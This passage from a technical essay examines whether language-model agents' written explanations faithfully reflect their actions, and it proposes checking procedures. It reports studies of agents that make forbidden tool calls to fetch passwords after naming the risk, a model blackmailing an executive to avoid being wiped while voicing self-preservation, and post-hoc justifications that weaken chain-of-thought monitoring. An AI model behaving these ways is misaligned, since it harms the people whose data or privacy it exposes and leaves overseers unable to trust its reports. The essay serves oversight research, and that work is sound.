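The problem with this argument is that when the rule calls for a raise, a player can err only by being too cautious. When staying in costs nothing, the pot odds are zero, so the rule calls for a raise with any equity above 0.05. If most decisions called for a raise, even random errors would mostly be too cautious. The 99.5% would mean more alongside the share of decisions in which a player could have been too aggressive.

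A further experiment gives better evidence for hedging. Wang told some of the Haiku players to apply the rule mechanically, without caveats about hand quality, and to raise even if the hand looked weak. Misapplications fell from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions, and agreement with the reference action rose from 60.6% to 68.8%. Haiku could evidently follow the rule more often than it did without these instructions. Of the remaining misapplications, 96.4% were still cautious.

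Wang points out that comparing a decision with the player's own rule works even if the rule is bad poker strategy. This is true for any single decision, but the totals still depend on the reference action because Wang looked for misapplied rules only among the decisions that differed from it.

### Agents that know better

Other experiments have found much larger gaps between what agents know and what they do. These experiments compare the action with a fact or diagnosis the agent stated, rather than with a decision, so they don't contradict the poker results.

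Deb and Krishnan (2026) tested something very close to an explanation field in *STOCKTAKE*. Their agents managed an importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks, and every order required a `rationale` as its first argument. The agents had to infer hidden problems, such as a congested port or a failing supplier, from noisy reports. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 all identified 84% to 88% of these problems, usually within a week, but two of the four had higher costs than a simple policy that ignored every warning sign.

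In the runs with long-lasting problems, 34% to 43% of the weeks in which the agent had correctly diagnosed a problem still ended with empty shelves. Deb and Krishnan warn that this is partly because a problem bad enough to notice is also bad enough to use up the stock. Some agents made the opposite mistake and paid too much for protection. The rationale doesn't contradict the order in either case. "The port is congested" is true and relevant, but it doesn't imply any particular quantity, so a consistency check has nothing to compare with the order.

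In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models tools that could reach confidential records and prompts designed to make the models misuse those tools. They examined 254 runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 made a forbidden call. In 222 of these, the model had named the risk in its reasoning beforehand. In one example, it recognised that the prompt was trying to manipulate it and decided to follow proper security practices. It then reasoned that the tools' own access controls could determine whether the user had permission, and requested four production passwords and keys.

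In this example, the two-step check shows that the model's action matched its final conclusion, which was to go ahead, but that conclusion did not follow from the risk the model had described. A reviewer who skims the explanation for signs of caution would find plenty. The count of 222 is approximate because it comes from an exploratory keyword search that Cartagena and Teixeira did not validate against human labels.

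Cartagena and Teixeira also counted runs in which the model made a forbidden call and then refused the request in its final message. With a prompt that encouraged tool use, this was true of 211 of GPT-5.2's 266 refusals. A refusal in the final message is therefore poor evidence that the agent left the data alone. These cases don't show that the model decided one thing and did another, however, because it may have fetched the data and then declined to pass it on.

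Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied gpt-oss-20b in a small grid where it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They describe three failures in which the model walked into a wall. When they asked it separately about the same position, it correctly reported that the wall was there. To measure such failures across 3,194 decisions, they estimated where the model believed it was from its internal activations, and how much it valued each position from its choices. The belief-action gap is

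$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}\big[g(a')\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[g(a)\big]$$

where $g(a)$ is the estimated value of the position that action $a$ leads to, averaged over the positions where the model might believe it is. The gap is zero when the model picks the action that looks best given its own beliefs and values.

Reasoning lowered the average gap from 0.467 to 0.268. Some of that drop may come from the measurement, because the estimated values predicted only 29.2% of new actions before reasoning, when guessing among four directions would get 25%, and 45.2% afterwards. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) reports a similar effect on tasks that always required a tool. In the version of Qwen3-235B without reasoning, correct judgments without a correct call were 42.6 percentage points more common than correct calls without a correct judgment. In the reasoning version, the difference was 2.0 points.

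These results and the file-lock experiment, in which actions followed the written conclusion more than the facts listed before it, suggest checking how an agent reaches its decision. An agent usually does what it has explicitly decided to do, but it is much less reliable at turning what it knows into a decision.

### Explanations rewritten to fit the action

A consistency check is useful only if mismatches last long enough for someone to see them. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) describes a procedure that removes them. The study examined how agents in groups influence one another when deciding whether to escalate or dismiss a security alert. Each agent, a copy of Llama-3.1-8B, wrote an answer and a one-sentence reason. The researchers' software then calculated the probability of each answer from the model's output and drew the action at random from those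 probabilities, so the action sometimes differed from the answer that the agent's reason supported.

In the runs where agents could see one another's reasons, the reason contradicted the drawn action in 27.2% of 92,874 decisions. The software discarded these reasons. In 11.0% of decisions the model wrote a new reason, so that other agents would see one that matched the drawn action, and in 16.2% the field stayed empty. Magistrali and Shani call the new reasons "post hoc justifications" and don't treat them as evidence of the model's reasoning.

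This is a rare case in which we know part of the true cause of an action. Suppose the model gives "dismiss" a probability of 55%, and a random draw selects it. The new explanation might be that all the records match. If the draw had gone the other way, the explanation might have been that the alert followed a suspicious change in permissions. Each explanation would match its action without mentioning the draw.

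Bayes' rule shows why consistency is worthless as evidence of faithfulness after such a procedure. Let $F$ mean that an explanation is faithful and $M$ that it matches the action. Then

$$\frac{P(F \mid M)}{P(\neg F \mid M)} = \frac{P(M \mid F)}{P(M \mid \neg F)} \times \frac{P(F)}{P(\neg F)}$$

Suppose that, without rewriting, 95% of faithful explanations and 70% of unfaithful ones match the action. A match then multiplies the odds that an explanation is faithful by $0.95/0.70 \approx 1.4$, which is weak evidence. A mismatch multiplies them by $0.05/0.30$, or one sixth, which is much stronger evidence. If the software rewrites every explanation that doesn't match, both match rates become 100%. A match then leaves the odds unchanged, and the log no longer contains the more informative mismatches.

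Ordinary agents can also end up with explanations written to fit their actions, even when no one intends it. This happens when a harness rejects a call because its explanation doesn't fit, then asks for a better explanation of the same call. Putting the explanation field at the end of a call has a similar effect on the first attempt, because the model writes the explanation after the rest of the call.

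### Training a model to agree with itself

Developers can also train models to act consistently with their explanations. They usually do this because rewarding only correct outcomes leaves the reasoning loosely connected to those outcomes. *GRPO-CARE* (2025) found that models trained this way on questions about images and video often reached correct answers that didn't follow from their reasoning. *OS-Oracle* (2025) describes a model trained to judge other agents' actions, which sometimes gave reasons for approving an action and then marked it as wrong. To correct this, training included an additional reward of 1 whenever the reason and the verdict agreed.

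Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *R2IF*, designed a more detailed reward for tool calls. It has three parts:

$$\mathcal{R} = 3\,\mathcal{R}_{\text{binary}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{cer}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{smv}}$$

$\mathcal{R}_{\text{binary}}$ is 1 if the model writes its reasoning before the call, in the right format, and the call exactly matches the correct one. Otherwise it is 0.

$\mathcal{R}_{\text{cer}}$ measures whether the reasoning helps a small "student" model write the call. The student reads the reasoning and attempts the call several times. The reward is the student's success rate with the reasoning minus its usual rate without it. If the student succeeds in four of five attempts with the reasoning and usually succeeds in two of five without it, the reward is $0.8 - 0.4 = 0.4$.

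$\mathcal{R}_{\text{smv}}$ scores each argument of a correct call. Suppose a user asks about the weather in San Francisco and the tool requires a city and a state. The reasoning earns credit for noting that requirement and for describing the change from "San Francisco" to "San Francisco, CA". The model earns the rest if the call contains the argument.

These are the overall scores on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool calls:

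| Training | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.6% | 66.5% |
| Reward for correct calls only | 64.3% | 70.7% |
| R2IF | 72.2% | 72.1% |
| R2IF without $\mathcal{R}_{\text{cer}}$ | 68.4% | 71.8% |
| R2IF without $\mathcal{R}_{\text{smv}}$ | 69.3% | 72.0% |
| R2IF without initial training on examples | 66.0% | 68.9% |

Cheng and colleagues highlight a 34.6-point gain for Llama, of which 26.7 points came from rewarding correct calls alone. The two rewards for reasoning each added three or four points for Llama and less than half a point for Qwen. On the smallest model tested, Qwen2.5-1.5B, R2IF scored lower than the simple reward (54.4% against 56.7%).

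The reasoning became more useful to the student. On the same benchmark, reasoning from the Llama model trained only on correct calls lowered the student's success rate by 12 points, while reasoning from the R2IF version raised it by 5. On a second benchmark, ACEBench, even R2IF's reasoning lowered the student's success rate by 28 points. Eight people rated R2IF's reasoning much more faithful than the alternatives (about 4.8 against 2.3 for the simple reward), but they judged only the text, so their ratings are better evidence of plausibility than of faithfulness.

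Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, trained a driving planner for agreement. The planner describes the scene, justifies a manoeuvre, names it (for example, "yield") and then outputs the path of the car. A second model, Pinocchio, checks five links in this chain, including whether the description fits the camera image and whether the path fits the justification. Training rewarded the planner both for staying close to an expert driver's path and for passing Pinocchio's checks. On about 20,000 held-out driving scenes from Germany, the results were:

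| Planner | All five links consistent | Path fits the named manoeuvre | Path error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 27.7% | 60.1% | 6.12 |
| Reward for path only | 43.4% | 73.6% | 4.17 |
| Reward for reasoning like an expert's | 57.5% | 78.3% | 4.28 |
| Reward from Pinocchio | 61.4% | 82.5% | 4.32 |

Pinocchio raised consistency the most, but the path error was about 4% higher than with the path reward alone. Gemini judged the final results and had also labelled Pinocchio's training data, so the planner may partly have learned to produce what Gemini labels consistent. In a separate check, Gemini's labels matched the majority of human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the link.

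Unlike in poker, the main mismatch in driving is between the named manoeuvre and the path. Before reinforcement learning, the manoeuvre already fitted its justification in 95.1% of cases, but the path fitted the manoeuvre in only 60.1%. In poker, the word for the decision is also the action, whereas a driving planner has to turn "yield" into a series of positions and speeds. A developer can't assume that an agent will reliably do what it concludes when the action takes a very different form from the words.

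### Acting on reasons or writing reasons that fit

An agreement reward is the same whether the model changes its action to fit the reason or its reason to fit the action. Let $a_e$ be the action that explanation $e$ implies. If the model writes the explanation first, the chance of a match is

$$P(M) = \sum_e p(e \mid c)\; p(a_e \mid c, e)$$

Training can increase $p(a_e \mid c, e)$, so that the model does what its explanation implies. It can also shift $p(e \mid c)$ towards explanations for actions that the model would take anyway. For example, an agent that deletes files whenever a folder looks crowded could learn to write "it is a duplicate" each time, so that its explanations match its actions without affecting them.

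Even when a model has to explain an action before taking it, it can write a good deal of its reasoning after it has effectively made its choice. Okcu and colleagues repeatedly interrupted gpt-oss-20b's reasoning and forced it to choose a direction. In half of the decisions, its preferred direction had stopped changing by 49% of the way through the reasoning. Where the text also announced a choice, the preference had usually settled hundreds of tokens before the announcement.

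Suppose the model is rewarded for correct actions as well as for actions that match its stated reason. If the reason is right but the action is wrong, the model can earn both rewards by correcting the action. If the action is right but doesn't fit the reason, it can gain only by changing the reason. What the model learns should therefore depend on which error it makes more often. In *Say One Thing, Do Another?*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that agents operating mobile phones more often reasoned correctly and acted wrongly than the reverse. Training could therefore improve the actions of at least these agents.

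R2IF's rewards don't show which of the two the model has learned. $\mathcal{R}_{\text{cer}}$ measures the effect of the reasoning on the student, not on the model that wrote it. A model that had already chosen the call could write a clear account of how to build it, and the student would follow it. $\mathcal{R}_{\text{smv}}$ applies only to calls that are already correct, so it rewards a better description of the call but can't reward the model for changing its choice.

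In a more revealing test from the driving experiment, Foutter and colleagues edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes and checked whether the planner's reasoning and path each responded to them. With Pinocchio's reward, both responded in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.5% for the planner trained on paths alone. Foutter and colleagues describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement over a leading driving model, but the percentages correspond to only five scenes and three scenes.

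Scored separately, the path responded appropriately in 21 scenes (31.8%) and the reasoning in only 12 (18.2%). In at least nine scenes, then, the car reacted to a hazard that the reasoning had not properly addressed. Some of those reactions may have been luck, since a car that slows down for no reason can also appear to be responding to a hazard. But they suggest that information about the hazard can affect the path without passing through the stated reasons, even after training for agreement. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and describe consistency as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

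Even the "necessary" part depends on the strict definition, in which every step must follow from the one before. Haiku's call with 0.42 equity does not meet that definition, although Haiku may have honestly reported the doubt that led to the call.

A developer can find out whether training has taught a model to act on its reasons only by changing the reason and seeing whether the action changes. Agreement between explanation and action doesn't show this, and rewarding agreement makes mismatches rarer without necessarily making explanations truer. A developer who rewards consistency should therefore stop treating mismatches as a warning sign of unfaithful explanations.

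### A checking procedure

The check works best when the agent states its facts and its decision in separate fields that a program can read. For the file-deleting agent, the decision needs to come before the name `delete_file`. A developer can add a tool called `propose_file_action`, which the agent must call first:

```json
{
  "file": "settings_old.json",
  "duplicate_of": "settings.json",
  "used_by": ["backup.sh"],
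  "decision": "delete"
}
```

Code then applies the user's rule to the agent's own facts:

```python
def implied_decision(p):
    if p["duplicate_of"] is None:
        return "keep"
    if p["used_by"]:
        return "ask"
    return "delete"
```

Here the rule implies "ask", so the agent has misapplied it. The program also compares `decision` with the call that follows, to catch an agent that decides to keep a file and then deletes it. Where possible, it should also check the facts, by comparing the two files and searching the scripts for the file's name, because a consistency check can't detect wrong inputs. In Wang's experiment, wrong inputs caused slightly more of Haiku's errors than misapplied rules did.

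If code can apply the whole rule, it should also make the decision. The model then only supplies the facts, so it can't misapply the rule. Asking the model for a decision is still useful when testing an agent, or when the rule covers only some cases and the developer wants to know how far to trust the agent with the rest.

Some explanations have to remain free text. Dong and colleagues had a second model read the agent's reasoning, together with the screen and the history, and predict the action it implied. This model might work out the right action from the screen, even if the reasoning is vague or wrong. Giving it the same screen with no reasoning would show how often that happens. Dong and colleagues also compared its verdicts with those of human annotators, but dropped the cases on which the annotators disagreed, which are probably the hardest. A developer should label a sample by hand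 and keep the difficult cases. They should also report how many explanations the program could not read, since Wang's phrase search found a conclusion in only about half of Haiku's answers.

When the check finds a mismatch, the harness should hold the call and have the agent decide again, rather than ask it for a new explanation of the same action. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Verify Before You Commit* that regenerating all of an agent's reasoning breaks the link between the criticism and the correction. Their method marks the faulty step, names the fault (such as a missing assumption or a contradiction), and sets a condition that the repaired step must meet before the agent acts. Whichever approach is used, the log should keep the original explanation and decision, because the mismatch is the most informative part of the record.

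Finally, the developer should count errors by direction, along with the opportunities for each. Suppose that the file agent makes 200 proposals:

| Decision the rule implies | Proposals | Agent more cautious | Agent bolder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 120 | 9 | not possible |
| Ask | 50 | 3 | 5 |
| Keep | 30 | not possible | 4 |

The agent leans towards deleting things. It was too bold in 9 of the 80 cases where it could have been (11%), and too cautious in 12 of 170 (7%). It made more overcautious errors in total only because it had more chances to make them. Telling this agent to apply the rule without hedging, as Wang told Haiku, would address its excess caution but might make its excess boldness, the larger problem, worse.

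## Testing whether the stated reason caused the action

A developer can test whether an agent's stated reason $e$ caused its action by replacing $e$ with a different reason $e'$ and checking whether the action changes. Choosing $e'$ is the hard part, because the result depends a good deal on that choice and on what the model can write afterwards.

### Cutting, corrupting and replacing the text

Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced a set of tests that later researchers have reused many times. They had models reason in writing before answering a question, altered the reasoning, and then had the models answer again:

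| Change to the reasoning | What an unchanged answer suggests |
|---|---|
| Cut it short | The model did not need the missing part |
| Insert a mistake and let the model continue | The model did not rely on that step |
| Paraphrase it | The exact wording did not matter |
| Replace it with filler, such as dots | The model did not need the content |

Researchers found that models relied on their reasoning much more for some tasks than for others, and larger models often relied on it less.

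These changes don't all measure the same thing. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tried two of them on five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with four kinds of yes-or-no question. Replacing the reasoning with dots changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But planting a mistake in the reasoning changed more than half of every model's answers about whether a sentence contains an anachronism. The models often followed the misleading reasoning even though they could spot anachronisms without any written reasoning.

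If editing an agent's explanation changes its action, that doesn't show that the original explanation caused the original action. Suppose an agent deletes `settings_old.json` because its name contains "old", but explains that the file is a duplicate. If a developer replaces the explanation with "it is the only backup", the agent may well keep the file. This would show that the new explanation can prevent the deletion, but not that the original one caused it.

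### When the model corrects the planted error

An unchanged answer can mislead too. Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, tested an agent based on GPT-4o by contradicting the first step of its reasoning and having it continue from there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then rated the similarity $S$ between the original answer $a$ and the new answer $a^*$ on a scale from 0 to 1. The faithfulness score is

$$\phi = 1 - S(a, a^*)$$

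If the answers are nearly the same despite a strong contradiction, the case counts as a violation. The results were:

| Type of question | Average score | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.062 | 92% |
| Science | 0.030 | 96% |
| Mathematics | 0.329 | 20% |

In one case, the agent had to start from the premise that humans do not cause global warming but still gave essentially its original answer. Khanzadeh concludes that on factual questions the reasoning is "Reasoning Theater" and that the model's stored knowledge determines the answer.

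But Khanzadeh also reports that the agent often noticed the contradiction in a later step and returned to its usual view. With $q$ for the question, $s'$ for the planted step and $r$ for everything the agent writes after it, the chance of an answer is

$$p(a \mid q, s') = \sum_r p(r \mid q, s')\; p(a \mid q, s', r)$$

If $r$ contains "that premise is wrong, because humans do cause warming", the answer can depend entirely on $r$ and still match the original. An agent that corrects itself this way can get the same score as one that ignores everything it writes. To tell them apart, a developer would have to look for corrections in $r$ and test whether removing them changes the answer. The low rate for mathematics is also ambiguous, since the agent may rely more on its steps there or may find planted errors harder to spot.

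An agent with tools is often right to ignore a falsehood planted in its explanation. For example, the agent reasons well if it reads there that `settings_old.json` is the only backup, compares the files, finds an identical copy and deletes `settings_old.json` anyway.

Khanzadeh describes a set of 500 questions but bases the overall violation rate of 76.7% on 30 audited cases, which corresponds to 23 violations. The three rates in the table can't come from the same 30 cases, because rates of 92%, 96% and 20% need at least 40 cases in total (12, 23 and 5). Even if 23 of 30 is correct, the 95% interval runs from about 59% to 88%.

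### Letting the model write the alternative

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) had the model write its own alternatives to a sentence instead of planting one. Models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same opening can lead to different continuations. The researchers kept everything before a given sentence, had the model continue from that point many times, and compared the outcomes with those of runs that kept the sentence.

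They used a scenario in which a model plays Alex, an assistant with access to a company's email. Alex learns that an executive called Kyle is having an affair and plans to wipe Alex at 5 p.m. In some runs, the model threatens to reveal the affair. For each of four reasoning models, they collected 20 pieces of reasoning that ended in blackmail and resampled the continuation 100 times from each sentence. A language model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from explicit blackmail to acceptance.

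The importance of sentence $S_i$ is

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

Here $p(A)$ is the distribution of outcomes when the sentence $S_i$ stays. $T_i$ is the sentence the model writes in place of $S_i$, and $T_i \not\approx S_i$ means the comparison uses only replacements with a different meaning. The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}[P \| Q] = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$ is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

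A model often returns to an idea a few sentences after the researchers have removed it. Macar and colleagues therefore measure *resilience*, the number of times they have to intervene before the idea stops reappearing. They also calculate a stricter version of the importance score, using only runs in which nothing similar appears anywhere later.

Statements of self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after about one to four interventions. Removing them had almost no effect on the outcome (strict importance of about 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences about planning the threatening email to Kyle had a larger effect. Macar and colleagues suggest that the models decided on blackmail by recognising their leverage and forming a plan, and that their statements about survival were mostly rationalisation.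 A reviewer reading the text would probably have concluded that survival was the motive.

Macar and colleagues call the self-preservation result a null finding, but they don't claim it rules out a drive for self-preservation, because such a drive could influence the model even when no sentence states it. The planning result needs more caution. The simpler importance score was about the same for every kind of sentence, so the contrast between the two results depends on the stricter score. A model that has settled on blackmail will usually describe it, so the runs without a planning sentence may mostly be runs in which the model chose something else. Planning sentences would then look influential even if they only reported a choice. The same bias would tend to raise the self-preservation score too, so it doesn't undermine the null finding.

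### Why planted text understates the effect

Macar and colleagues also compared planted sentences with sentences the model would plausibly have written itself. At influential points in the reasoning, they inserted a sentence that expressed doubt, raised an ethical concern or suggested an alternative. These sentences were handwritten, taken from other models, or taken from a different run of the same model. To get the second kind, they sampled many continuations from the model at the same point and picked one with the intended meaning.

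The planted sentences had almost no effect on behaviour, while the resampled ones changed it much more and in some cases eliminated blackmail. In the blackmail scenario, 24% to 28% of the planted sentences had no effect on the text immediately after them, compared with 11% of the resampled ones.

This is probably because a model has learned to continue text coherently. If "Wait, this would be wrong" interrupts a confident plan, the easiest continuation may be to dismiss it and return to the plan. The model is more likely to develop a doubt that it could have raised itself at that point, because that doubt fits the preceding text. A weak response to planted text may therefore mean only that the model rejected something out of place. This could also explain why changing "locked" to "unlocked" in the file-lock experiment altered only one decision, while swapping in reasoning that the same model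 had written for another history altered many. But the resampled sentences were probably also more specific to Kyle and his emails, so better arguments may account for some of the difference.

### A resampling test for the file agent

The following counts are invented. Suppose that before the file agent either deletes a file or asks the user, it writes two sentences: "`settings_old.json` duplicates `settings.json`. I will remove every file with 'old' in its name." The developer wants to know which sentence affects the agent's choice.

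To test the plan, the developer runs the agent 100 times with both sentences in place. Then the developer resamples from just before the plan until there are 100 runs in which the agent writes something different:

| | Delete | Ask |
|---|---|---|
| Plan kept (100 runs) | 90 | 10 |
| Plan replaced, but it returns later (60 runs) | 54 | 6 |
| Plan replaced, and it never returns (40 runs) | 16 | 24 |

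Across all 100 runs with a replacement, the agent deletes the file 70 times, so the simple importance is

$$0.7 \ln\frac{0.7}{0.9} + 0.3 \ln\frac{0.3}{0.1} \approx 0.15$$

In the 40 runs where the plan never returns, it deletes the file only 40% of the time:

$$0.4 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.9} + 0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.1} \approx 0.75$$

The simple score is much lower because the agent usually restores the plan. As with blackmail, the agent may already have turned against deleting the file in some of the 40 runs, so 0.75 may be too high.

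To test the other sentence, the developer keeps "`settings_old.json` duplicates `settings.json`" and lets the agent write the rest again. The agent deletes the file in 160 of 200 runs (80%). In 50 runs where it never mentions duplication, it deletes the file 39 times (78%). The importance is about 0.001, so the agent seems to be acting on the file's name, and a user who reads only "it is a duplicate" would get the wrong reason. But 50 runs are too few to be sure, because the 95% interval for the change in the deletion rate runs from a drop of about 15 percentage points to a rise of about 11. Narrowing it to 5 points either way would take roughly 500 runs of each kind.

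When the explanation is a field in the tool call, the developer resamples from the start of that field. This tests the explanation's effect only on the arguments after it, because the model has already chosen the tool. Testing the choice between deleting and asking therefore requires an explanation written before the call. If the model also reasons before explaining, the developer can keep that reasoning fixed to isolate the effect of the explanation. These tests require an interface that lets the developer supply the beginning of the model's output.

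### Causes that work through the text unmentioned

A sentence can influence an action and still leave out what prompted it. Macar and colleagues studied this in DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They found 40 questions on which the hint raised the chance of the hinted answer by at least ten percentage points. For each, they chose one run in which the model gave that answer without mentioning the hint.

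Macar and colleagues next removed the hint from the prompt, gave the model the first $i$ sentences of its earlier reasoning, and had it finish from there 100 times. The more of these sentences they included, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The rise was usually gradual, and no single sentence accounted for it. They call this "nudged reasoning", meaning that the hint slightly biases many choices about which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. For example, the model wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had a hint.

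The gradual rise is weaker evidence of nudging than it looks, because Macar and colleagues picked runs that ended in the hinted answer, and the reasoning in those runs should lead towards that answer whether or not a hint inspired it. The drop in "Wait" is better evidence that the hint changed how the model reasoned, because it comes from comparing runs with and without hints.

In another experiment, Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview candidates for an IT job. Macar and colleagues kept each résumé the same and changed only the name, to suggest a Black or White man or woman. They used eight résumés on which the model's decisions varied, grouped similar sentences into clusters, and measured the effect of each cluster $C$ as

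$$\text{Effect}(C) = \mathbb{E}_{s_i \in C}\big[\,p(\text{yes} \mid s_1, \dots, s_i) - p(\text{yes} \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})\,\big]$$

A sentence's effect here is the average change in the chance of an interview when the model writes a sentence like it. Sentences that called the candidate overqualified lowered the chance, and remarks about skills unrelated to the job, such as speaking Spanish, often did too. "Therefore, the answer is no" came before a refusal 99% of the time but had a tiny effect, because the earlier text had already determined the answer. Someone who only counted which sentences accompany refusals would have ranked it near the top.

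Sentences that favoured an interview were somewhat more common when the name suggested a Black woman than when it suggested a White man (a correlation of 0.25). In a separate regression, the choice of sentences accounted for an average of 77.5% of the difference in decisions between these candidates, though this was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. The regression did not use resampling, so it shows an association but does not test causation. If the regression is right, the name affected the decision mainly by changing which considerations the model wrote down. "Overqualified" could then be a real cause of a refusal, even though the model might not have written it for a candidate with a different name.

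### When the text can matter at all

A model processes the whole prompt before it writes its first token. If that processing determines the action, the explanation may only report a choice already made. Several experiments look for signs of this in a model's hidden state, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* describes a probe, a simple classifier that predicts whether a task needs a tool from the model's hidden state at the end of the prompt. Some tasks, such as adding small numbers, were easy without a tool, while others, such as multiplying numbers in the trillions, were practically impossible. The researchers labelled a task as needing a tool if the model failed without one. Given one task that needed a tool and one that didn't, the probe scored the first as more likely to need one 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the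 model.

This shows that the information was available before the model wrote anything, but not that the model had decided what to do. The labels record whether the model needed a tool, not whether it called one, and the two often differed. Qwen3-1.7B, for example, made 864 tool calls on 750 easy tasks. Asking for written reasoning first lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 79.5% to 31.2%, because the model said it would call a tool and then failed to produce a valid call.

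The researchers then used the probe to choose a sentence for the start of the model's reply, such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Across the models, tool calls fell by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7 percentage points, although the Llama models followed the sentence only partly. So one sentence before an action can change it even when the model already has the relevant information. Even a sentence supplied by software can have this effect, perhaps because there is no earlier reasoning in the reply for it to contradict.

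Cox and colleagues' probes come closer to detecting a decision, because they predict the model's own final answer. The team recorded the hidden state just before the reasoning began and averaged it separately for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and "no". The difference between the averages, $\mathbf{w} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{yes}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{no}}$, gives a direction, and the probe checks how closely a new hidden state points that way. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B, where a probe score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

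| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Acceptable social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Plausible sports sentences | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The answer was easiest to predict in advance on the tasks where reasoning made little difference to accuracy. On logical deduction, where reasoning helped most, the models apparently worked out more of the answer as they wrote.

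To test whether the direction affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of $\mathbf{w}$ to the hidden state as the model wrote. This often reversed the answer, and was more effective than equally large changes in random directions. Sometimes the model invented a fact to support its new answer, for example that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases it stated correct facts but drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. The intervention continued while the model wrote its answer, however, so it may have changed the answer directly rather than by changing an earlier decision. The intervention also had little success on the one reasoning model the team tried.

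A probe can also detect something other than a decision, and much of what it detects may be the model's next word. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) examined Qwen3.5-4B as it weighed several candidate answers in writing. Just before the model named a candidate that it would later reject, one probe identified that candidate 96.6% of the time. A similar probe for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected by chance. In the model's conclusion, a probe could not identify the final answer sixteen tokens before the model wrote it, but identified it 85.7% of the time one token before.

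This objection applies less to Cox and colleagues, because their probes read the hidden state before any reasoning, when the answer was not about to appear. The pattern also reversed in a different test. While Qwen3-8B was reasoning about exam questions, the final answer was easier to read than the next candidate. Han and colleagues changed the model, task and probe together, so they can't tell what caused the reversal.

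Stronger models seem able to do more without writing. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this to perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text. For $N$ tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\Big)$$

so better predictions give a lower number. OpenAI found that lower perplexity in the base model, the version that exists before later training, goes with a better ability to solve problems without written reasoning. Some changes in architecture also improve this ability. OpenAI treats it as an imperfect proxy for how hard a model is to monitor, but expects monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models improve. On the forum LessWrong, draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further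 evidence for the link and urges every leading lab to publish its own figures.

An explanation field holds very little text, often about a simple choice. A strong model can probably decide whether to delete one file without writing anything, though it may need to write out steps to reorganise two hundred. A developer can test whether an agent needs the written text by switching off both the reasoning and the field. If the agent still takes the same action in 98% of cases, requiring an explanation changes few of its actions, however relevant the explanations sound.

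Training might make reasoning more informative again. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards a model when its reasoning carries more information about its output. The method made reasoning easier to monitor in three models where earlier training had made it harder to monitor, and more relevant to the final answer in models without that problem. But like the rewards for agreement, it can also reward reasoning that only reports an answer that was already fixed.

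### Whether a reader can tell which sentences mattered

Resampling takes too much computation for everyday use, so most people judge an explanation by reading it. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models, acting as readers, can identify the important steps in a model's reasoning. In one geometry problem, a step suggested that the model might have made an error in the problem setup, and a later step suggested that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. The earlier step made no difference to the chance of reaching the model's final answer, while the later one uncovered a wrong sign and raised that chance from about 52% to 94%, even though the two steps look equally important.

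Du and colleagues measure importance as advantage, a term from reinforcement learning:

$$A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s)$$

$V(s)$ is the chance of reaching the final answer from the text so far, and $Q(s, a)$ is the same chance after adding step $a$. Both were estimated from 50 continuations at each step. A step counted as consequential if there was at least 95% confidence that it changed the chance by more than ten percentage points. When Qwen3-1.7B worked on mathematical reasoning with its long reasoning mode switched off, only about 2% of its steps were consequential.

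When other language models read this reasoning and rated each step, even the best scored far below what the noise in the measurements would have allowed. Du and colleagues then trained models specifically for this task. Across two test sets, the trained models did much better on reasoning that ended in a wrong answer:

| | Wrong final answer | Correct final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Score for ranking the steps (chance is about 0.02) | 0.18–0.32 | 0.065–0.10 |
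| Approximate ceiling set by noise | 0.6 | 0.51–0.64 |
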